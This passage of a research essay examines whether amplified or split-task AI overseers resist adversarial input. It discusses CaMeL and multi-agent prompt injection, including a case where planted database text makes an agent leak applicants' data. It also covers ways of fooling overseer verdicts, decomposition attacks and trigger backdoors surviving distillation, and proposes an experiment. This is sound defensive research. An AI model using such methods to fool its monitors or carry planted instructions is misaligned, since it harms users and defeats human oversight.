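4. The interpreter checks the rules for sending messages and, if they allow it, sends the text to the address in "email".

The planning model never sees the messages or the address. An instruction planted in the channel to delete a file has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. But planted text could make the quarantined model return a different address, and the message meant for Bob would then go to someone else. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such systems mathematically, has a similar example in which planted text can't change an email's subject or body, but the recipient's address remains untrusted. A rule against sending messages to untrusted addresses would prevent the mistake, but it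 would also block this request, since Bob's real address came from the channel too.

In CaMeL, a variable such as "email" lets the planner refer to text it hasn't read, as a pointer does in meta-execution. But CaMeL's quarantined model reads all the messages at once, whereas Christiano's workers open only small fragments. His workers also decide what to ask after seeing earlier replies, while CaMeL's planner writes every step in advance. CaMeL enforces the separation in software, but meta-execution depends partly on workers choosing their words carefully.

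CaMeL controls actions better than it protects judgements, and an overseer's main job is to make judgements. If a CaMeL system reviewed a proposed plan, text hidden in the plan couldn't make the system send an email, but it might cause the quarantined model to return "safe". The attacker would still have to fool a language model reading a whole document, so jailbreaks would remain relevant evidence about that model.

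When the danger is an unwanted action, separation can give a much stronger guarantee than training a model to resist attacks. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) compares an agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys planted text. The first agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use planted text to learn anything about the user's data that they couldn't also learn from the second. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted material, it permanently gives up every tool that planted text could misuse.

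The proof holds no matter how easily the model is fooled. It assumes that each planted instruction triggers only one tool call, that the model follows these instructions on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker can't time the agent's steps. It covers only data leaks from a single agent, so it doesn't rule out a wrong verdict. Dongol also notes that when a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, an injection can still corrupt its answers.

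### Security and task completion

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in groups of agents, where a lead agent hands parts of a task to specialists. Such a group resembles an amplified overseer more than a single agent does. The paper compared no CaMeL, CaMeL inside each agent, and an extended version, multi-CaMeL, that also controls what agents pass to each other. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded in 949 tests of each combination of model and arrangement.

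| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so a perfect score on this benchmark proves little. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed. Dongol cites work in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences. The zeros for multi-CaMeL deserve more confidence because a proof supports them, but the proof covers only the agents' choice of actions. The tests left out CaMeL's optional rules about data, so they don't show how well those rules work.

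The protection makes the agents less useful. On 112 professional tasks with no attacker, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences. The smaller losses for strong models are encouraging for Christiano's approach, which also trades some ability for security.

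### How one bad answer spreads

Every attack that succeeded against groups of agents that each used CaMeL did so by turning one agent's data into another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with a request to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. The lead agent gets the information from a database agent and includes a summary in its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats everything in those instructions as its user's words. When the researchers planted an instruction in the database, the messaging agent also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

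Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any group of two or more agents can fail in this way if one of them has a tool that returns untrusted text and agents can put what they receive into later instructions. Securing each agent therefore doesn't secure the group. Langlois made the same argument about meta-execution in 2018.

Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The lead agent can write "send the provided content to the recipient" in the first and pass the summary as a variable in the second. The messaging agent's planner receives only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the protection doesn't rely on the lead agent to keep that output out of its instructions.

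A question tree has the same gap whenever a worker reads one answer and uses it to write the next question, as H did in the 2018 experiments. Pointers help if workers pass material on without opening it. Once a worker opens a fragment and describes it, the attacker has some influence over what the next worker reads. Christiano replies that fragments are too small, and workers too careful, for much of that influence to get through. Multi-CaMeL doesn't depend on small fragments or careful workers, but it is much more restrictive.

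Even if instructions can't spread, wrong answers can. A simple calculation, which doesn't come from a published source, shows how far. Let every question lead to b subquestions, through d levels. Let q be the share of bottom-level answers that are bad, and c the chance that a worker notices and discards a bad answer from the level below. The expected number of bad answers that affect the final result is then

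q × [b(1 − c)]ᵈ.

With ten subquestions per question and one bad answer in a thousand, workers who notice half of the bad answers they receive let through an average of about 0.13 bad answers in a tree with three levels and 16 in a tree with six. If they notice 95%, the averages are about 0.0001 and 0.00002. If b is the number of subquestions per question, a deeper tree is safer only when workers notice more than 1 − 1/b of the bad answers they receive, which here is 90%.

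The defender's odds are better if the attacker can plant only one bad answer. If each of ten levels has an even chance of catching it, the answer reaches the top about once in a thousand attempts. That would be the kind of multiplying protection Christiano wanted, but it requires the levels to make independent mistakes. If the workers are copies of one model and all overlook the same thing, an answer that gets past the first level will get past the other nine, and the attacker succeeds half the time.

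### Harm that no single part reveals

Checking every answer separately may still miss a harm that comes from combining them. In Christiano's example, one worker describes what the user wants and another works out which action best fits that description. Both answers may be accurate, and a judge who reviewed each one separately would approve both. But any description of a person's wishes leaves something out, so a group that searches hard for the action that best fits the description may choose one that the user would have stopped.

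The same limit applies to deliberate misuse. A safeguard that judges each request separately can't detect a harm that lies only in the combination of requests, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Adding more judges above the first doesn't necessarily help. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each judge receives only the text the previous judge passes on, later judges have no more detailed information than earlier ones. The result doesn't apply if the system also passes on other evidence, such as a record of where each answer came from.

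A better reply is to review how the parts fit together. CaMeL makes this easier because it writes the whole plan as a short program before running anything. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker that examines the possible paths through such a program and tests them against rules that cover the entire run. CaMeL's own step-by-step checks don't express such rules well. One example rule requires approval before the system cuts a computer off from its network. A similar rule could require the user's consent before the system acts on a description of that user's values.

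However, someone must first recognise the pattern as dangerous and write the rule. Christiano expected his own approach to avoid such harm mainly because he expected researchers to understand its causes better. A large question tree may also be too long for one reviewer to read, and several reviewers who each read part of it may miss the combination just as the workers did. This reply therefore works for short plans and known dangers, but it does not protect a large group facing an unfamiliar danger.

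### Computations that no worker sees

Langlois also warned that an attacker might write an input that a meta-execution group runs as a program. For example, a document might contain a long table of rules, such as "at row 4, if the symbol is 0, go to row 7", and a question about where following the rules leads. Each worker looks up one row and reports it correctly without knowing what the whole calculation does, yet the group may act on the result. A shared budget limits how long such a program can run but doesn't stop a short one from being harmful.

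CaMeL's fixed plans partly address this. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch the system takes, but it can't add a new one. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's version of Python also excludes open-ended loops. A table of rules in a document therefore remains data unless the planner has written a program to follow it. The quarantined model might follow the table in its own reasoning, but it can't call tools and could only return a value.

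Fixing the program in advance makes the system less flexible. An overseer investigating a suspicious plan usually needs to ask questions that it didn't think of before reading the plan. A planner can prepare with general questions such as "is [x] safe?", but it can't foresee everything, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that fixed programs caused some of the failures on harmless tasks. If the planner could revise its program after reading each answer, untrusted text could influence the program again. Langlois's objection is therefore stronger against the flexible groups that amplification needs for open-ended questions than against rigid systems.

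### Whether the gains multiply

Christiano's plan requires each round of amplification to multiply the effort needed for an attack. The sharding study tested combinations of several kinds of structure. When Opus 4.8 faced the best of six legal memos, it accepted 33.7% of unmet requirements with each requirement split further. Adding opposing sides, cross-examination and a call to settle disagreements barely changed the rate, at 34.0%. Using only an opposing advocate lowered it to 16.3%, but using opposing sides and a call to settle their disagreements raised it to 40.9%. In this test, extra layers of structure didn't multiply the protection, and some reversed the improvement from the opposing advocate.

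These were different methods combined, though, rather than repeated rounds of one method with a newly trained model each time. The tests also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how long an attacker needed to find one that worked.

CaMeL makes some attacks impossible if its assumptions hold and leaves attacks on the quarantined model's answers about as easy as before, so its gain is neither multiplicative nor additive. Adding more agents under multi-CaMeL preserves the guarantee but doesn't strengthen it. CaMeL's parts stay separate while in use, so it avoids the weaknesses that distillation might add, but it provides no evidence about how much protection would survive if a single network learned to imitate the whole system. When a system is repeatedly split and retrained, each round multiplies the attacker's effort by an unknown factor, which could be below one.

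## What experiment would settle the matter

Christiano ended his 2016 proposal with two tests that he thought would be easy to run with people as workers. In the first, researchers would check whether a group that splits up an argument can judge it at least as well as someone who reads it directly. In the second, they would pick a simple idea and check whether the group can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an adversary writes the inputs.

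The research organisation Ought (2020) ran something close to the first test. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built a tree of subclaims and quotations to support the claim. A second expert added quotations against it. Other participants, who hadn't read the review, each judged single steps without seeing the rest of the tree. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

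Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the group classified 69% of claims correctly. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and another reasonable pass mark gave 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Under one setting, the group accepted nine of the 25 false claims. In eight of these, participants had overlooked that key evidence was missing, which is hard to notice from a fragment.

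This was only part of Christiano's test. Experts who had read the whole review did the splitting, and nobody compared the group with participants who read the review directly. Neither of his tests measures how much effort an attack takes, and neither includes distillation, so even clear success in both wouldn't show that a trained overseer is secure.

### A proposed design

The following design is a proposal and doesn't come from a published source. It compares several overseers on the same job, approving or rejecting spending requests at an imaginary company. Each request has about 5,000 words of records and a letter of up to 1,000 words from the person making it. A program generates the records and the company's rules, so it can label the requests that break a rule. Some rules depend on facts that appear only in the letter, such as the purpose of a purchase, so an overseer can't ignore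 the letter.

Searchers try to write a letter that gets a forbidden request approved. They can't change the records, and the letter must state the relevant facts truthfully. They attack these systems:

- **Single model:** one language model reads the whole request and gives a verdict.
- **Vote:** copies of that model each read the whole request and vote, using as much computation in total as the split group.
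- **Split group:** copies of the same model work through pointers, and no copy may hold more than 30 words of material at once, including replies from colleagues.
- **Distilled model:** one model, trained on the split group's verdicts, reads the whole request and answers directly.
- **Second round:** copies of the distilled model form a new split group, and another model learns from that group's verdicts.
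- **People:** a small group of people works under the same limits as the split group, and other people read whole requests alone.

The vote shows whether any benefit comes from splitting the work or only from doing more of it. The single model should also be as good as its designers can make it, because beating a carelessly instructed model would be only weak evidence for splitting. Akinwande and colleagues found that when a judge had few legal requirements to check, asking it to fill in a table with a quotation for each one worked as well as sharding (0.614 and 0.611 on their measure of agreement with experts).

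The experiment includes people because Christiano's overseer derives from a careful human, but their part has to be small because their judgements take so much time. If one decision takes 200 judgements of 30 seconds each, or 100 minutes of work, then testing 20 letters from each of ten searchers would take about 330 hours of human work. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists two tools that could help, Mosaic and Patchwork, both built for splitting questions into smaller ones.

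### Making the comparison fair

An overseer could resist attack by rejecting everything, so before the search the researchers should adjust each system to approve 95% of permitted requests that come with ordinary letters. They should also choose tasks on which all the systems are about equally accurate. If the split group can't reach that accuracy, the results will show that splitting reduces capability but won't clearly show how it affects security.

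The experiment should separate ordinary mistakes from failures caused by a particular letter. If an overseer wrongly approves one forbidden request in a hundred, a searcher can find a failure by trying a few hundred requests with plain letters. The targets should therefore be requests that every system rejected in 20 out of 20 runs with a plain letter. A new letter counts as a failure if it gets such a request approved in at least 10 of 20 fresh runs. Christiano left rarer failures to reliability amplification, since voting can remove them.

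Searchers need the same time limit and tools for every system, and a full description of how each one works, including its instructions and how it splits tasks. They also get a copy of the original model to practise on. The researchers assign them to systems at random, so that the best searchers don't all attack the same one.

The main measurement is the number of hours a searcher works before the first confirmed failure. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) similarly argues for measuring jailbreaks by effort, but uses computation instead of hours. It estimates how much computation an attacker uses before half of the attempts succeed. Between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, this amount rose twentyfold for one kind of attack, but less than threefold for another kind that took less computation. Searchers should therefore be free to choose their methods, because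 the easiest attack determines how secure a system is.

Their way of counting would mislead here, however, because it includes the computation used by the model under attack. A system can therefore look harder to break merely because it uses more computation. A split group that makes 200 calls per decision would seem far more secure than a single model even if the same letter fooled both. The experiment should count the searcher's own time, record the number of letters tried, and leave out the overseer's computation. The researchers also need enough computing power so that searchers don't wait longer for the slower systems.

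### Gain and retention

Two ratios summarise the results of each round:

gain = hours to defeat the split group / hours to defeat the single model

retention = hours to defeat the distilled model / hours to defeat the split group

In the second round, the first distilled model replaces the single model. Gain and retention correspond to m and f in the earlier model of distillation. Their product compares the distilled model with the one it replaces, so a round makes the fast model harder to attack only if the product is above one.

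Suppose that 20 searchers attack each system and each stops after 40 hours if they haven't succeeded. The results might look like this:

| System | Searchers who succeeded | Total hours searched | Hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Vote | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| Split group | 16 | 400 | 25 |
| Distilled model | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Second split group | 13 | 520 | 40 |
| Second distilled model | 20 | 240 | 12 |

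Four of the 20 searchers failed to defeat the first split group. Averaging only the other 16 searchers' times gives 15 hours, which is too low because it leaves out the longest searches. If the chance of success is about the same in every hour, the right estimate is the total time all 20 spent divided by the number of successes, or 400/16 = 25 hours.

The first round has a gain of 5 and a retention of 0.4, so their product is 2. The distilled model takes twice as long to defeat as the original, although it has lost more than half of the group's security. In the second round the gain is 4 and the retention is 0.3, so the product falls to 1.2. A cap on the security of trained networks would produce this kind of drop, and an experiment with only one round would not have shown it.

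These numbers give only rough estimates. The 95% interval for the first gain is about 2.6 to 9.6, which is enough to show that splitting helped. The interval for the first product is about 1.1 to 3.7, and for the second about 0.6 to 2.2, so the experiment could not show whether the second round helped. Detecting a 20% improvement would take about 230 successful searches of each distilled model. Automated searchers could complete that many, and human searchers would show whether the automated ones were missing easier attacks. The six systems in the table take 1,580 hours of searching, less than participants spent in Anthropic's first bounty programme.

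### When no one finds a failure

Suppose instead that all 20 searchers spend 40 hours each on the split group, 800 hours in total, and none succeeds. If the group took 267 hours to defeat on average, the chance of no success in 800 hours would be only 5%, so 267 hours is a reasonable lower limit on the average. The gain would be at least 53 if the single model takes exactly 5 hours to defeat, and at least about 33 after allowing for the uncertainty in that figure.

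The product of the two ratios would still be 2, because it depends only on the two fast models. But if nobody defeats the distilled model either, the retention is unknown. Both systems might take 300 hours to defeat, or one might take 300 and the other 30,000. The researchers would need longer searches, better searchers or a weaker starting model.

Ehghaghi and colleagues record the effort needed to break a model as infinite when fewer than half of attempts succeed within ten queries. Treating such a model as infinitely secure would be a mistake. One version of Tulu 3 was recorded as needing infinite effort to break with two kinds of attack, although 31% of attempts with one kind and 42% with the other had succeeded.

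### Planting a known weakness

The main experiment would show whether attacks became harder, but not clearly why. Giving the starting model a known, harmless weakness, like the magic phrase in Christiano's example, would make the cause clearer. This variant would also serve as his second test, since the phrase is an idea the group should be able to avoid.

The weakness should be harmless and easy to detect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model trained to include a fact about whales in its answer whenever a code word appears. The variant proposed here would replace the code word with an unusual three-word phrase. A program can search the workers' messages for the phrase and the group's answer for whales, so nobody needs to judge whether the behaviour was bad.

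1. The researchers train the starting model to react to the phrase. They also choose six other phrases of the same length, to check that it doesn't react to any odd wording.
2. They put the phrase into letters and give them to the split group. The workers don't know which phrase is dangerous.
3. Searchers who do know the phrase then write letters that don't contain it but might lead a worker to write it.
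4. The researchers train a new model on the group's answers and test it with the phrase, with the other six, and with none.

If the group mentions whales as often as the single model in step 2, splitting has failed at the task for which Christiano thought it most promising. If the group fails only in step 3, the number of letters a searcher must try shows how much careful and partly random wording protects the group. Step 4 shows whether the weakness returns when one model learns to do the group's work.

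The details of step 4 matter. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing kinds of planted trigger and found that they mostly failed to pass to students trained on ordinary text. So if the new model doesn't react to the phrase, the group may deserve no credit, because the model may never have seen the phrase in training.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, included the trigger in 5% of the training prompts. Their trigger was a rare two-letter string that made a model refuse ordinary requests. They compared teachers and students from three families of models on the trigger and on six other strings. When the string could appear anywhere in a request, the results differed between families:

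- Qwen teachers refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% with other strings. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so the weakness hadn't passed on.
- Gemma teachers refused almost 100% and 14%. Their students refused 79% and 26%, so the weakness had passed on and become less specific.

A test that used only the trigger would have missed that Gemma's students had begun to react to more of the wrong strings.

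Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with answers written by people and the fixed refusal wherever the trigger appeared. When the trigger came at the end of the request, Llama students learned to react to it almost as selectively as students with a teacher did. The smallest student, from the Qwen family, reacted about 10% of the time without a teacher and 95% with one. Because examples alone can teach the behavior in some cases, step 4 needs a comparison model that trains on the same letters with correct answers from the program. If that model ignores the phrase just as well, the group's answers weren't what removed the weakness. The main experiment needs the same comparison, because training on many correct verdicts might make a model harder to fool even without a group.

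The trigger phrase should also appear in several positions. Gemma teachers reacted to it anywhere in the request, but when the training prompts had always ended with it, their students reacted only when it came at the end.

The students in these studies began without the trigger, but in the 2018 version of iterated amplification the same network kept training from round to round. A network that already has the weakness might keep it because nothing in the new training removes it. Step 4 should therefore run twice, once starting from a clean model and once from the model with the planted phrase.

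This variant can show whether amplification removes a weakness the starting model already had, but it provides no evidence about weaknesses that training introduces. Real weaknesses may also be less specific than a phrase, but if splitting can't deal with a phrase, it is unlikely to do better with a misleading argument.

### What the results would mean

One side holds that jailbreaks of single models are weak evidence about an amplified overseer, while the other expects an overseer made from language models to share their weaknesses. The table shows what different results would mean for each side. The product of gain and retention is above one only when retention is above 1/gain, so a gain of 5 requires a retention above 0.2.

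| Gain | Retention | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 1 in both rounds, and above the gain from voting | Above 1/gain in both rounds | The first side is right for this kind of task. Jailbreaks of the starting model are a poor guide to the final overseer. |
| About 1, or no better than voting | Any | The second side is right about this way of splitting. An attack on one worker is good evidence about the group. |
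| Below 1 | Any | The second side is right, and splitting has made matters worse. |
| Well above 1 | At or below 1/gain | The slow group is more secure, but the fast model isn't. Jailbreaks remain good evidence about any system that uses the fast model alone. |
| Well above 1 in both rounds | Above 1/gain in the first round, close to it in the second | The dispute stays open. Security has reached a cap, and better training might raise it. |
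| Well above 1 for people, about 1 for models | Any | Jailbreaks count against amplification with language models as workers, but not against a group of careful people. |
| Unknown, because nobody defeated the split group | Unknown, because nobody defeated the distilled model | The dispute stays open until stronger searchers try. |

The results in the worked example would fall in the fifth row. The researchers should define "well above 1" and "about 1" before the search, because afterwards each side will be tempted to choose the limits that suit it.

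A failure would settle less than a success in one respect. Christiano didn't claim that every way of splitting work improves security, so a low gain would count against only the instructions the workers followed. Proponents could keep proposing new instructions indefinitely. To limit this, proponents could write the instructions themselves, and both sides could agree in advance how many revisions to test. Each revision would need new searchers, because the old ones would already know how the system fails.

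Two successful rounds would show for the first time that at least one form of Christiano's proposal works under attack. They wouldn't prove that the gains continue, but they would justify paying for a third round.

### Who decides that an overseer has failed

In the spending task, a program can check whether the answer is right. More realistic tasks, such as reviewing a research plan, have no such program, and researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested how well such judges measure jailbreaks. People labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had called harmful, drawn from four models under several kinds of attack. By the paper's counts, they judged only 1,437 of the answers (22%) harmful.

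The study then compared other judges with the human labels on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. This understates the judges' general accuracy, because the sample left out every answer that the first judge had called safe, including the obvious refusals. But an experiment that stops at the first reported failure depends on how well its judge labels the kind of answers that were in the sample.

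False alarms would make the gain look smaller than it is. Suppose the scoring judge wrongly reports a failure once in every 50 hours of searching on average, and the single model takes 5 hours to defeat while the split group takes 25. Some searches would end early on a false alarm, so the measured times would be about 4.5 and 16.7 hours, and the gain would appear to be 3.7 instead of 5. No system could appear to take more than 50 hours on average, so the judge's mistakes would look like a limit on the security that training can produce.

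The error also depends on the method of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack which tries many variations, up to 10,000 per request, accumulates false alarms. In one comparison, it looked like the strongest attack but turned out to be the weakest after correction for the judge's errors. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them agreed on the wrong answer. Collecting several apparent successes for each request did make the results more reliable.

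People should therefore check every reported failure before a search ends, without knowing which system produced it. They should also check a sample of the attempts the judge marked as unsuccessful, since a missed failure makes a system look more secure than it is. We can't tell from the study how common such misses are, because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed.

Even a perfect count of wrong approvals would include both ordinary mistakes and the failures that concerned Christiano, in which an overseer stops trying to do what its user wants. Reviewers could read the workers' messages to separate the two, but there may be too few of the serious failures to calculate a gain.

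### Attacks on the splitting itself

Unlike a single model, a split group needs software to divide the text, workers to describe fragments to other workers, and one worker to combine the answers. An attacker may find any of these parts easier to exploit than the model. For example, harmful content spread over several fragments may look innocent in each one. Shavit (2026), in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection*, tries to solve this problem by having a lead model combine evidence from different parts of the text.

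Every such failure should count, including software faults, because a real attacker would exploit any of them. But the researchers should record which part failed. If most failures come from how the software splits up letters, they can fix that and run the search again. If most come from workers who repeat an attacker's wording in their own descriptions, the problem lies in the part of the proposal meant to provide protection.

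Running the split group with limits of 10, 30, 100 and 300 words would test Christiano's prediction about short inputs. If the results are about the same at every limit, any gain must come from another part of the design.

### Whether the results would apply to stronger models

An experiment this large would probably use small models, and its results might not hold for the systems that most need oversight. Repeating it with three sizes of model from one family would show whether gain and retention rise or fall with ability. The training method should stay the same across sizes, because it can also affect how easily a model is attacked. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive stages in the training of Tulu 3 and found that the effort needed for one simple kind of attack halved between an early stage of instruction training and the final one.

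The attacker's ability matters too. Christiano wanted security against attackers cleverer than the defenders, and researchers can imitate this by having the most capable available models attack a group of much weaker ones. If the gain disappears when the attackers become more capable, the method protects only against attackers like those in the first test.

### What published work already covers

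The sharding study by Akinwande and colleagues comes closest to the first three systems. However, every call received the whole work, and the study reported success rates rather than the effort needed for an attack.

Shavit did divide the text among worker models, which each screened one segment and together caught 98% of a set of jailbreak attempts, while one model reading everything caught 60%. This is weak evidence. The system also cleaned up and decoded the text before screening it, took up to three times as long to run, and faced no attacker who adapted to it. The figures for the single model are also inconsistent, since they include both false alarms on harmless inputs and a precision of 100%, which would require none. Shavit, the sole author, works for a security company.

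When the workers are people, Ought's experiment covers how they judge separate steps but not how the task is split into those steps. Its attackers were experts who argued for a false claim and had only one attempt. Sumit and colleagues provide most of the method for the planted phrase, although their teachers were single models.

There is less evidence on retention. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) trained pools of models on the outputs of a shared teacher and attacked them. In one test, individual models' robustness fell by 5.3%, while a measure of the pool's robustness fell by 15%. A second-round group built from several distilled models might therefore lose more security than testing any one of them would show.

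The 2018 experiments trained a model on a group's answers over many rounds, but did not include an attacker. No published study appears to have trained a model on the verdicts of a group that reads only small fragments and then measured how long an attacker takes to defeat that model. Nor does any study appear to have built a second group from such a model and attacked that group.
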